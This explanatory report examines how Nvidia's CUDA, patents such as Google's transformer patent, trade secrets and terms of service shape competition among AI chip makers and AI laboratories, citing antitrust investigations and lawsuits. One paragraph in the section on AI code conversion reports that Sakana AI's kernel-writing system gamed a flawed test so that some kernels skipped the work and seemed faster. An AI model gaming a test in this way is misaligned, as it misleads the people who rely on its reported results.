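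Rewriting a kernel in another language is often easier than making it fast on another chip, because its speed also depends on the details of the chip. Suppose a kernel multiplies two matrices that each have 4,096 rows and columns. It uses every number in the first matrix 4,096 times. Fetching the number from the main memory each time would leave the chip idle while it waits for data, so the kernel computes the result in square tiles and keeps the numbers for one tile in a small, fast memory. With tiles 128 numbers wide, it fetches each number only 32 times (4,096 ÷ 128). Wider tiles would need fewer fetches but may not fit in the fast memory, whose size varies from chip to chip. Nvidia's GPUs also run calculations in groups of 32, while AMD's data-centre GPUs use groups of 64. A kernel written for groups of 32 may run slowly or give wrong answers on those AMD chips.

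Developers usually write for CUDA first because most of their users have Nvidia chips, and customers buy Nvidia chips partly because new software works on them straight away. Katz and Shapiro described the same indirect network effect between computers and software.

### What the licence forbids

Anyone who installs CUDA must accept NVIDIA's end-user licence agreement (*EULA*, 2026), which allows developers to write applications "only for use in systems with NVIDIA GPUs". IBM once attached a similar condition to its punched-card machines, though customers rented those machines and CUDA is free.

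Another clause bars developers from reverse engineering the output of Nvidia's tools, such as a compiled program, to translate it to run on another company's chips. Trade secret law allows reverse engineering, so Nvidia uses a contract to prevent it. Tom's Hardware reported that the clause appeared in the licence files installed with CUDA 11.6 but not in those of the previous two versions. The clause seemed to be aimed at a translation project called ZLUDA and at some Chinese chip makers.

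The clause bans the translation of compiled output, not source code, and developers own the applications they write. A company that has its own source code can therefore probably convert it with AMD's tools and recompile it. A customer who bought a finished program usually has only the compiled version. That customer may never have accepted Nvidia's licence, but the developer did, and Nvidia requires developers to distribute their applications on terms consistent with its own.

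Nvidia can also end the licence of anyone who takes part in a lawsuit against it over the software. A company that depends on CUDA would risk losing it by challenging the terms in court. Nvidia warns in the licence that it may make future versions incompatible with earlier ones, as IBM did when it changed the connections to its disk drives. Nvidia says it generally keeps versions compatible, and it has good reason to, since a change that broke competitors' translation tools could also break its customers' programs.

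### Why ZLUDA has struggled

ZLUDA lets a compiled CUDA program run unchanged on another company's GPU. When the program calls one of Nvidia's libraries, ZLUDA handles the call instead and passes the work to an AMD equivalent. In the setup check in ZLUDA's documentation, for example, AMD's MIOpen library replaces Nvidia's cuDNN.

The programmer Andrzej Janik started ZLUDA in 2020 to run CUDA programs on Intel's chips and abandoned it in 2021. AMD then paid him for about two years to make it work on its own GPUs. Phoronix's *AMD Quietly Funded A Drop-In CUDA Implementation Built On ROCm* found that many real programs ran without any work by a developer. AMD stopped paying in 2024, and Janik released the code publicly. That August AMD asked him to take it down, as Tom's Hardware's *CUDA-beating ZLUDA breathes new life with financial backing from unknown party* reported. He rebuilt the project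 with money from an unnamed sponsor, but that funding has since ended. ZLUDA is now a "weekend project", according to Tom's Hardware's *CUDA emulator for AMD GPUs Zluda loses funding with v6 release*.

The forum post *Open-Source AMD GPU Implementation Of CUDA "ZLUDA" Has Been Taken Down* attributes ZLUDA's removal to AMD, not to any threat from Nvidia. AMD may have feared a lawsuit. It may also have had a commercial reason to drop the project, because a perfect translator would encourage developers to keep writing for CUDA, and AMD would have to imitate each new version after Nvidia released it.

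### What *Google v. Oracle* settled

A competitor that writes its own version of CUDA still has to use many of the same names, or existing programs won't work with it. The US Supreme Court considered this kind of copying in *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc.* (2021). Google wanted programmers who knew Java to write applications for its Android phones, so it copied about 11,500 lines of Java's declaring code, which names each function and specifies its inputs and outputs. For example, a line might declare that a function called "max" takes two numbers and returns one. Google wrote its own implementing code, which in this example finds the larger number.

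Oracle, which owned Java, sued for copyright infringement. The Court ruled by six votes to two that Google's copying was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Google had copied only 0.4 per cent of the 2.86 million lines in question and had used what it copied to build a new platform for smartphones. The Court also took account of the effort programmers had put into learning Java. It said that enforcing the copyright would turn the declaring code into "a lock limiting the future creativity of new programs".

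AMD's HIP copies CUDA in roughly this way. For example, the CUDA command that reserves memory on the chip is cudaMalloc, and AMD's is hipMalloc. The ruling helps AMD but doesn't guarantee that it would win, because the Court assumed that copyright could protect declaring code without deciding whether it does, and because fair use depends on the facts of each case. Oracle's version of Java was poorly suited to smartphones, so Android took few sales from it, whereas AMD sells its GPUs to the same data centres as Nvidia. A judge might therefore find more harm to Nvidia than the Court found to Oracle, and might also see less that is new in AMD's use. But programmers have put at least as much work into CUDA as they had into Java, so the argument about locks would be just as strong.

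The ruling does not protect anyone who copies the implementing code, which in CUDA's case includes the tuned libraries. It also doesn't settle whether a licence can forbid what copyright law allows. American courts have often enforced contracts that ban reverse engineering. In the European Union, a contract can't remove the right to decompile a program where this is necessary to make an independently written program work with it. It is uncertain whether this right covers translation for a rival's chip.

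### Ways round CUDA in late 2026

AMD's HIPIFY tool converts CUDA source code to HIP, largely by changing names. Phoronix cautioned in 2024 that HIPIFY was not a simple or guaranteed solution, especially for programs that need the best possible speed. Spectral Compute's SCALE compiles CUDA source code for other chips, and the Chinese chip maker Moore Threads has a conversion tool called Musify.

Programmers can also reduce their dependence on CUDA by writing fewer kernels in it. Triton, an open-source language that OpenAI released in 2021, lets a programmer describe what should happen to each tile of data and leaves many of the chip's details to the compiler. The same Triton code can run on Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs. PyTorch has used Triton since 2023 to generate kernels automatically, so many researchers use it without knowing. Triton removes the dependence on Nvidia's language, but the fastest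 tile size differs between chips, so someone still has to find it for each one.

Google avoided CUDA by designing its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and the software to program them. It trains its Gemini models on TPUs. Anthropic uses TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's GPUs, and in October 2025 it announced it would use up to a million TPUs. That month, OpenAI made large agreements with AMD for GPUs and with Broadcom to develop OpenAI's own chip.

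These alternatives have not yet ended Nvidia's lead. Nvidia reported $51.2 billion of data-centre revenue for the three months to October 2025, including networking equipment. AMD reported $4.3 billion for the three months to September, including ordinary server processors. Nvidia's share of the two firms' total was about 92 per cent. This overstates Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing, because Google keeps many of its TPUs for its own use, and these never appear as chip sales. In late October 2026, *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* (Bao, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, still described Nvidia as dominant in AI chips, although AMD had by then won contracts worth billions of dollars from several AI laboratories and cloud companies.

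### Can AI convert the code?

If AI could convert CUDA programs cheaply and well, much of the lock-in would disappear. AI has already made other large conversions cheap. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines that runs JavaScript code, from one programming language to another. Anthropic's Claude did the work in 11 days with one engineer supervising it.

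Part of this success should carry over to CUDA. Most of a typical AI program is ordinary code that loads data, saves results and calls the libraries, and AI can convert that in much the same way. Kernels are harder to convert because they must give correct answers on a different chip and also use that chip efficiently. Bun runs on the same processors in either language, so the new version only had to pass its tests and run about as fast as the old one.

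Small losses of speed add a lot to the cost of training a large AI model. Suppose a training run costs $100 million on Nvidia's chips, and competing chips with the same theoretical speed would cost $75 million for the same number of hours. If the converted kernels run at only 70 per cent of the speed of the originals, the run costs about $107 million. The switch saves money only if the new kernels reach more than 75 per cent of the old speed.

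*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI models could write fast kernels to do the same work as 250 calculations written in PyTorch. The best models' kernels gave correct answers and matched PyTorch's speed in fewer than 20 per cent of cases. Those models are nearly two years old and were tested without much help, so current systems should do far better.

A system that can test its own work and try again does better even with older models. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that proposes changes to a program, measures the results and builds on the best ones. The system found rules for choosing tile sizes that made the kernels used to train Gemini 23 per cent faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. It took days to do the kind of tuning that had taken engineers months. Those kernels run on TPUs,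 so AI can already do expert tuning on a chip that doesn't use CUDA.

An AI system can also find ways to score well without doing the job. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that seemed to make some calculations 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers found that some of its kernels had exploited a flaw in the test to skip the work, and the company acknowledged the problem. Better tests can catch this, but a subtle error in a kernel might show up only after weeks of training, so a cautious laboratory would still want experts to check the code.

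AI therefore weakens the protection CUDA gives Nvidia, probably a great deal for ordinary programs and less for the most finely tuned kernels. But Nvidia can use the same systems to tune its own libraries for each new chip, and AI models have far more public CUDA code than HIP code to learn from.

### Software lock-in and the advantage in chips

Even a free and perfect CUDA translator would leave Nvidia with other advantages. Nvidia sells fast chips together with the networking equipment that lets thousands of them work as one machine. It also has a strong position in supply. Nearly every maker of advanced AI chips depends on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and only three companies make most of the fast memory the chips need, so even a competitor with excellent software has to wait for manufacturing capacity and memory.

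Whether CUDA locks in a customer depends largely on how much that customer spends on chips. If other chips did the same work as Nvidia's for 20 per cent less, a laboratory that spends $1 billion a year on chips would save $200 million a year by switching. If converting its software cost $50 million, it would recover the money in three months. A small company that spends $1 million a year would save $200,000 a year. If its conversion cost $600,000, it would need three years to recover the money, and by then Nvidia might have released something better. If AI cut the small company's conversion cost to $60,000, it would recover the money in less than four months.

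Anthropic and OpenAI can easily afford to convert their software, and both have arranged to use other chips, yet they still buy a great many from Nvidia. The quality and supply of Nvidia's chips must therefore matter more to them than CUDA does. CUDA probably matters more to universities and smaller companies, which have fewer engineers and often rely on programs others wrote.

A regulator could order Nvidia to drop the clause against translation, which might help smaller customers. But the order would do little for a laboratory that already has portable software and cannot get enough chips from anyone else.

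### Investigations in France, China and the United States

The French competition authority has paid the most attention to CUDA itself. French officials raided Nvidia in 2023. In June 2024 the authority published an opinion, *Generative artificial intelligence* (2024), that raised concerns about the AI industry's dependence on CUDA. The opinion listed possible abuse by chip suppliers first among the risks to competition, according to heise online's *France wants to take action against Nvidia's AI dominance*. In July 2026 the authority said its investigation of Nvidia was nearly complete (Stanciuc 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). Investigators must still decide whether to issue a statement of objections, which would set out formal accusations, and Reuters' *French competition authority's Nvidia probe nearing end* noted that Nvidia may face no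 penalty.

China's case concerns Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, which China's market regulator approved on conditions meant to protect competition. In September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken those conditions and China's anti-monopoly law, according to Xinhua's *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025). The regulator could fine Nvidia between 1 and 5 per cent of its previous year's sales in China. The announcement came during trade talks with the United States, and Fortune (2025) reported that analysts saw it as a way for China to gain leverage. This timing makes the finding weaker evidence that Nvidia broke the rules.

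The US Justice Department began its inquiry under President Biden and has continued it under President Trump. It covers Nvidia's acquisitions, its investments in other companies and the way it sells chips. Bao writes that officials are asking whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and processors based on Groq's technology. That would be a form of tying that depends on the shortage of chips, not on CUDA. Such inquiries often take years and may not lead to a lawsuit.

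Groq designs chips for inference, the running of AI models after training. In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired several of its executives, including its founder, Jonathan Ross. Most reports put the price at $20 billion, though *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (Kitson, 2026) gives $17 billion. The companies did not submit the deal for a merger review, according to Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia's acqui-hire of Groq*. In March 2026 Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia that the deal seemed designed to avoid such a review (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia's $20 Billion Groq Deal Queried by Warren, Blumenthal*, 2026).

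The Justice Department is now examining the same question. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, explains why the case may be hard to prove. Merger law mainly concerns whether control of a company has changed, and a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control. Groq still exists and can license its technology to others. But a chip company that loses its founder and other leaders may no longer be much of a competitor, even if it keeps its legal rights. The department could seek fines but probably won't try to undo the deal. Nvidia's spokesperson called the deal an example of the American system rewarding entrepreneurs and benefiting consumers.

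The department is also asking about Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy it for $12.93 billion (Axios, *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*, 2026). Officials want to know whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of "a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether Nvidia could use the site to harm competitors (Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026). Nvidia could, for example, make the versions of models that run best on its own chips the easiest to find, which would give developers who had begun to move away from CUDA a reason to return.

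Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will stay open and keep supporting other companies' chips. It expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. A regulator could make the promise a binding condition of the deal, as China did when Nvidia bought Mellanox, but somebody would have to check that Nvidia kept it. The first finding that Nvidia had broken the Mellanox conditions came five years after the deal was approved.

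## Patents on machine-learning methods

Bell, RCA and Xerox owed much of their power to patents, but patents have so far done little to keep one AI laboratory out of another's market. Google owns patents on the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, yet OpenAI, Anthropic and many others build transformers and compete with Google.

### What Google's transformer patent covers

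Google researchers introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Most earlier language systems read a sentence one word at a time. A transformer can compare all the words at once, which makes training much faster. Google filed its first patent application for the transformer on 23 May 2017, 20 days before the paper appeared. The order mattered because many countries refuse a patent on something the applicant has already published. Google's Canadian patent on the design dates from October 2023.

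Google's second American patent on the design, *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), has 18 claims. The first covers a computer system that turns an input sequence into an output sequence, such as a question into an answer. The system must include a decoder, which produces the output piece by piece. Each stage of the decoder must use self-attention, which lets every word draw on the words before it.

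Self-attention gives each word three sets of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The system compares one word's query with the keys of other words to calculate a weight for each, then mixes their values in those proportions. Suppose a model has written "the cat chased the ball until it". The query for "it" might score 2 against "cat", 1 against "ball" and 0 against "chased". If the system weights each word in proportion to *e* raised to its score, as the 2017 paper does after scaling the scores, the three words get 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The patent's first claim requires queries, keys and values but not this formula, so a competitor could not avoid the claim by calculating the weights differently.

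It is less clear whether the claim covers today's chatbots. The original transformer had an encoder, which read the input, and a separate decoder, while most current language models have only a decoder. A commenter in the online discussion *How unusual is the fact that there is no AI monopoly* argued that the patent therefore doesn't apply to them. But the first claim does not mention an encoder. A later claim adds attention to the encoder's output, and American courts usually presume that a feature added in a later claim is not required by the earlier one.

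A defendant could argue that the first claim refers to the output of an encoder when it says that the decoder receives "a respective representation of each of the network inputs". Google also applied separately for a patent on decoder-only transformers, *Attention-Based Decoder-Only Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Goodrich, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020), which suggests that it did not want to depend on the earlier patent alone.

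A broad claim covers more competitors, but it is also more likely to cover earlier work, which would make it invalid. The examiner granted the patent after considering several earlier papers on attention, including one from February 2017 in which Daniluk and colleagues gave a language model separate keys and values. A court could disagree with that decision. The official copy of Shazeer and colleagues' patent shows no extra time for delays, so if the patent stays valid, it should last until May 2038, 20 years after Google's first full application.

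### Which inventions count as abstract ideas

American law does not allow patents on abstract ideas, including mathematical formulas. In *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court confirmed a two-step test. A court first asks whether a claim is directed to an abstract idea. If it is, the court asks whether the claim adds an inventive concept, something more than an instruction to carry out the idea on an ordinary computer. Alice's patents covered using a computer as a go-between to make sure both sides of a trade could pay, and the Court held them invalid.

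Machine learning is largely mathematics, so this rule could threaten many patents on it. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*, decided in April 2025, the federal appeals court for patent cases held that applying ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data doesn't qualify for a patent. Recentive owned patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which programmes television stations should show. It pointed out that its models kept learning from new data, but the court answered that this is how machine learning normally works. The court also held that doing the job faster than people did not make the software patentable.

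The court did not rule out patents on improvements to machine learning itself. Under its reasoning, a patent on using a neural network to write bus timetables would probably fail, but one on a training method that needs half as much memory would have a better chance.

The US patent office has encouraged applications of the second kind. In August 2025 it told examiners not to reject a claim as abstract unless it was more likely than not to be ineligible. In September a panel that included the office's director, John Squires, overturned the rejection of a Google DeepMind application for a way to train a model on new tasks without making it forget earlier ones. The panel treated this as an improvement in how the model worked. The office made the decision, *Ex parte Desjardins*, binding on its examiners in November and added it to their manual in December. Britain's patent office has also adopted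 the European Patent Office's standards for AI inventions, as World IP Review's *GenAI patents see 'full-scale spike', says WIPO* (2026) noted.

American courts do not have to follow the patent office's guidance, so a laboratory could obtain a patent under that guidance and then lose it in a lawsuit. The wording of a claim also affects the risk. *Claiming the Attention Layer*, by the law firm Fenwick, explains that some applicants describe what a transformer does but not how. This can give them broad coverage, but a claim to a result alone looks more like an abstract idea. Google's claim is safer than Recentive's because it describes the parts of a particular network, though a defendant could still argue that those parts amount to mathematics.

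### Hidden training and the risk of a countersuit

To prove infringement, a patent owner must show that a competitor's system contains every element of at least one claim. The basic design of a system is often public, as with OpenAI's GPT, where the "T" stands for transformer. Training methods are much harder to check. A patent might cover presenting training data in a certain order, but two models trained in different orders might still give similar answers, so an outsider could not tell which one infringed. A court can make a defendant reveal its methods, but the owner first needs enough evidence to bring a plausible case.

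Patents on training methods may also fail to cover models trained abroad. In *Bayer v. Housey* (2003), the appeals court held that the right to block imports made by a patented process covers physical goods and not information. A laboratory that trained a model overseas could argue that the model's parameters are information.

An AI laboratory that sues a competitor may face a countersuit. Suppose the laboratory expects to win $300 million, but the countersuit has a 5 per cent chance of shutting down one of its products, worth $10 billion. The expected loss from the countersuit is $500 million, so the laboratory is better off not suing. This reasoning fits Google and Microsoft, which both own thousands of patents and sell many products. It explains less well why Google has not sued OpenAI, which had only 35 patent filings worldwide in late 2025, according to *Accelerating GenAI patenting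 activity*, a report by WIPO, the United Nations' patent agency. Most of those filings covered product features such as image generation and text editing.

Google has other reasons for restraint. It has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies it with chips, so a lawsuit that hurt Anthropic would hurt Google too. An American court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, and a patent campaign against AI competitors would attract more attention from antitrust officials. SCM's defeat by Xerox suggests that refusing to license a valid patent would probably not break the law in itself, but Google might not want to test this. Such a campaign would also be awkward for Google because its *Reforming the patent system to support American innovation* objects to the cost of fighting claims over patents that the patent office should never have granted.

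Google has also licensed some of its patents by releasing code for the original transformer under the Apache 2.0 licence. The licence lets users of the code use any Google patents that the code necessarily infringes. A user who sues, claiming that the code infringes a patent, loses that permission. The licence does not clearly protect a competitor that wrote its own transformer from scratch, as the large laboratories generally have.

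### Publication and promises not to sue

AI researchers publish so much that it is hard to patent a basic method before somebody else has described it. Companies sometimes publish a method deliberately to stop others from patenting it. *Sequence Transduction Neural Networks With Localized Self-Attention* (Ding and Soricut, 2019) describes a transformer in which each word attends only to others within a fixed distance. The two Google researchers wrote it in the style of a patent application but posted it on a public website, where examiners can cite it against later applicants. Publication cannot defeat an application filed earlier, and applications usually stay secret for 18 months, so a publisher may not know that one exists.

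OpenAI has promised to use its patents only defensively, but the promise does not protect anyone who makes a patent claim against OpenAI or its users, or who harms them. "Harm" is vague enough that a competitor might not want to rely on the promise. Google pledged in 2013 not to sue over certain patents used in open-source software unless someone attacked it first, but that pledge covers only the patents it lists. Such promises make a surprise lawsuit less likely, but they are weaker than the orders that made Bell and RCA license their patents for free, because a company writes its own pledge and chooses the exceptions.

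### Who owns AI patents

Companies have applied for large numbers of AI patents. WIPO counts patent families, each of which covers the filings for one invention in different countries. Its figures, reposted by Belarus's patent office, NCIP (2026), show that new families in generative AI rose from about 14,000 in 2023 to more than 37,800 in 2025. The total for 2024 and 2025 was over 56,000, more than in the previous ten years combined. These figures include applications that may never become patents. Esfandiari (2026), in *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time*, reported that grants for AI as a whole had also reached a new record.

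The Japanese investment company SoftBank published nearly 3,000 of the generative AI patent families in 2024 and 2025, according to WIPO. *China Figures Prominently in WIPO Report Showing Generative AI Patent Activity Tripling* (Brachmann, 2026) lists three Chinese companies after SoftBank: Tencent with 2,702, the insurer Ping An with 2,240 and Baidu with 1,902. Together the four companies have less than 18 per cent of the total. Inventors in China account for more than 43,000 families, or about 77 per cent, but these belong to many separate companies, universities and state bodies.

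Google ranks seventh, Microsoft ninth and IBM tenth in WIPO's *Top Generative AI Patent Trends in 2025*, while OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten. The firms with the best-known models are not the ones with the most patents. Patent counts are a poor measure of quality, and a single patent on a method that everyone needs could matter more than SoftBank's whole collection. But nobody appears to have combined the important AI patents as RCA and its partners did with radio, or to hold anything like Xerox's thicket of copier patents.

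### Lawsuits from outside the laboratories

Organisations that don't run leading AI laboratories have brought the recent lawsuits. In July 2026 the University of Tennessee's research foundation sued Anthropic over two patents on computing inspired by neuroscience, seeking damages and an order to stop the alleged infringement. Reuters described it as probably the first patent case against the company (*University of Tennessee sues Anthropic over neural network technology*, 2026). In September Many Worlds 2T Innovations sued OpenAI over five AI patents (Quinn, *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation*, 2026).

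On 12 November 2026 Flinn Artificial Intelligence Technologies, a little-known Texas company, sued Anthropic and OpenAI separately in Delaware over patents on attention. Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* reported Flinn's claim that Anthropic had used the patented methods in its chatbot, Claude. According to an analysis that ChatGPT wrote from the two complaints, published in Hetzscholdt's *Flinn AI Technologies has sued OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the dispute involves five patents with 1,080 claims in total. The company also alleges that the two AI firms' reasoning, memory, search and coding features infringe.

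The patents all date from 2025, but the inventors, Steven Flinn and Naomi Moneypenny, filed their first applications in August 2015 and January 2016. American law lets an applicant add new claims to an old application if the original text supports them, so an owner can write claims after seeing what the industry sells. If the patents are entitled to their early dates, the 2017 transformer paper came too late to invalidate them. Anthropic and OpenAI would need older evidence, such as 2014 research on attention, or would have to show that the original text did not describe what the new claims cover. The patents should expire around 2036.

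No court has yet decided whether the patents are valid or whether either laboratory infringes them. If Flinn sells no AI system, the laboratories cannot threaten it with a countersuit. But a patent owner in that position usually wants money. Since *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), American courts have not automatically ordered infringers to stop, and an owner that only licenses its patents often fails to get such an order because payment would compensate it.

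These lawsuits are therefore more likely to add costs than to close a laboratory, and the costs would burden small firms most. If defending a case costs $4 million, a company with annual revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.04 per cent of that revenue, while one with $20 million would spend 20 per cent. Patents owned by outsiders could therefore strengthen the leading laboratories against smaller rivals.

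### Inventions and applications written by AI

AI could make it much cheaper to build a patent thicket. Suppose a lawyer charges $10,000 to draft an application and official fees are $2,000. A company with $12 million could file 1,000 applications. If AI cut the drafting cost to $500, the same money would pay for 4,800. A company could ask an AI system for hundreds of variations on a competitor's method and try to patent each one.

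Applications still have to pass examination. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a patent must enable a skilled person to make and use everything it claims, which is hard to do for thousands of untested ideas. AI also helps examiners and defendants find older work. As skilled engineers routinely use AI, judges may decide that more inventions are obvious. An opponent can also use the same systems to publish ideas in bulk before anyone patents them, without paying official fees. But an overworked patent office could grant many weak patents, and each would cost money to challenge.

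The inventor must also be human. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents that named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor, and in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) the appeals court ruled that only people can be inventors under American law. The patent office's November 2025 guidance treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. A person who uses it can obtain a patent only if they conceived the invention, meaning they formed a definite and complete idea of it in their own mind. PYMNTS's *Patent Offices Race to Define Who Owns Agentic AI Inventions* (2026) reported that AI agents were producing inventions faster than patent offices could settle who owned them.

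The rule is difficult to enforce because the office normally accepts the inventors an applicant names and seldom sees how they worked. But falsely naming an inventor can make a patent unenforceable, and a defendant in a lawsuit could demand records of the engineer's exchanges with the AI system. If a system found a better training method with no human contribution beyond a general request, the laboratory could not lawfully patent it in the United States. It could publish the method, but it would have to keep it secret to preserve its lead.

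## Secrecy, contract terms and distillation at the leading AI labs

Patents have not stopped the leading AI labs from competing, so the labs rely more on secrecy and on the terms they set for customers. According to lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, companies are turning to trade-secret lawsuits because AI has few other legal protections and they compete fiercely for engineers. But secrecy is limited because researchers can leave and customers can read the models' output.

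### Weights, methods and data

The most valuable secret is a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Toner (2026) explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that a thief who copied them could run the model without the months of work and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it. A model with 3 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill three terabytes, which is small enough to steal.

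Training methods are harder to protect because they are so short. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, points out that an important one may fit in a single sentence. For example, a lab might spend $20 million on experiments to learn that a promising method stops working on very large models. A researcher who remembers that result and changes jobs can save the new employer that expense without taking any files.

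The laboratories also keep their training data secret, including examples written by experts and rankings of good and bad answers. Outside suppliers provide some of this data, so thieves can target them too. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from one supplier, Mercor. Others have stolen from the laboratories directly. An intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and in January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing files that largely concerned Google's AI chips. The law can punish such thefts, but it can't remove the knowledge a competitor has gained from them.

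### From open papers to closed models

Much of this secrecy is recent. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and listed its main sources of training data. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out both, along with the training method, and OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. In 2024 OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its o1 model and showed users a summary, again partly for competitive reasons. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back some papers on generative AI for six months.

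DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers still publish detailed papers and release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. This limits what the American labs can gain from secrecy, because a secret method loses its value when another company independently discovers and publishes it, which trade secret law allows.

Toner adds that the labs could disclose a good deal, such as safety test results and how much they use AI in their own research, without helping their competitors. Little of this information overlaps with the secrets that make a model good.

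### Engineers who change employers

Elon Musk's company xAI went to court to try to stop employees from taking its secrets to a rival. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had admitted stealing secrets about its Grok models to take to OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching xAI staff and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code.

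Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI on 24 February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reported her finding that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who had moved there at around the same time. In March, xAI filed a new complaint with more detail about how OpenAI had recruited Li. It alleged that OpenAI had asked about his past projects and worked out where he would fit best.

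Lin dismissed that version on 15 June and did not let xAI amend it again. She considered such questions a routine part of hiring and reasoned that otherwise an employer might face a lawsuit whenever it asked about a candidate's past work, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The ruling means that a company needs evidence that its competitor asked for the secrets. IBM had such evidence in the 1970s, because Telex had promised one of its engineers a bonus for copying a disk drive. The ruling does not decide whether Li took anything, which is the subject of xAI's separate case against him.

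Apple has made trade-secret allegations in a California case involving OpenAI. OpenAI responded with a nearly identical accusation, that a former OpenAI employee had given Apple confidential files about an unreleased AI product. It asked the judge for time to investigate and perhaps file counterclaims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. When both sides have hired from each other, each risks having to show its files to the other's lawyers, which may push them to settle.

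A company could avoid the problem of proof by making engineers promise not to join a competitor. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, has refused to enforce most of these non-compete agreements since 1872. Since 2024, its law has also made them void regardless of where the employee signed. Most other American states enforce them if their length and scope are reasonable. The FTC tried to ban them nationwide in 2024, but a Texas court blocked the rule, and the FTC abandoned its appeal in 2025.

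English courts also enforce reasonable non-competes. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used them to keep some British staff out of competing jobs for up to a year on full pay. After a year, much of what an engineer knew about an unreleased model would be out of date. Non-competes do seem to make people less likely to change jobs. Matt Marx and colleagues found that after Michigan began to enforce them in 1985, inventors there became less likely to change jobs than inventors in states that still did not enforce them. Laboratories in California cannot rely on non-competes, so they have to retain people with pay and shares, and limit what each employee can see.

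### Clauses against building a competitor

The labs have more control over their customers, who must accept terms of service before using a model. Several labs forbid customers to use a model to build a competing one.

| Company | Position in its 2025 terms | Exception or condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Customers could not use outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI | Businesses could train some tools for sorting data, for their own use |
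| Anthropic | Customers could not build competing products, including by training AI models | Anthropic could approve exceptions for businesses |
| Google | Developers could not use the Gemini service to develop competing models | A separate clause banned attempts to extract the model itself |
| Meta | Users could train other models on the outputs of recent Llama models | The new model's name had to begin with "Llama" |
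| DeepSeek | The licence for its R1 model allowed users to train other models on its outputs | None of note |

OpenAI's clause covered what a customer did with the outputs, while Anthropic's covered any product the customer built. Anthropic's could therefore apply to a company that used Claude to write the software for a rival service, even if the company trained no model on Claude's answers. Neither clause precisely defined competing, which matters because a general-purpose model can compete with many products.

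Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that courts would enforce clauses like these. American copyright protects only work created by humans, so most model outputs have no copyright, and the weights may not have any either. Many providers also say that customers own the outputs. A lab that restricts the use of outputs is therefore setting conditions on something it probably does not own.

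A lab can still argue that the customer agreed to its terms. But federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that would create what amounts to a private copyright, and courts disagree about when a contract does this. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that restricted the use of telephone listings nobody could copyright. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim that Google had broken the terms of the website Genius by copying song lyrics, which Genius did not own. In 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco used similar reasoning to dismiss claims by the social network X against a company that had copied public posts by X's users.

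Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be less willing to enforce clauses against competition than clauses against harmful uses. California's law on non-competes also applies to contracts between businesses, but in those cases a court first asks whether the restriction harms competition. A contract also binds only the people who accepted it. If a customer posts 10,000 of ChatGPT's answers on a public website and a competitor that has never had an account collects them, the competitor has not broken any contract with OpenAI.

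When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no model maker had asked a court to award damages for a breach of these terms or to order a breach to stop. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislation to decide which uses of AI are harmful, because private terms can also discourage honest research and competition. They accept that this leaves companies with fewer ways to prevent misuse.

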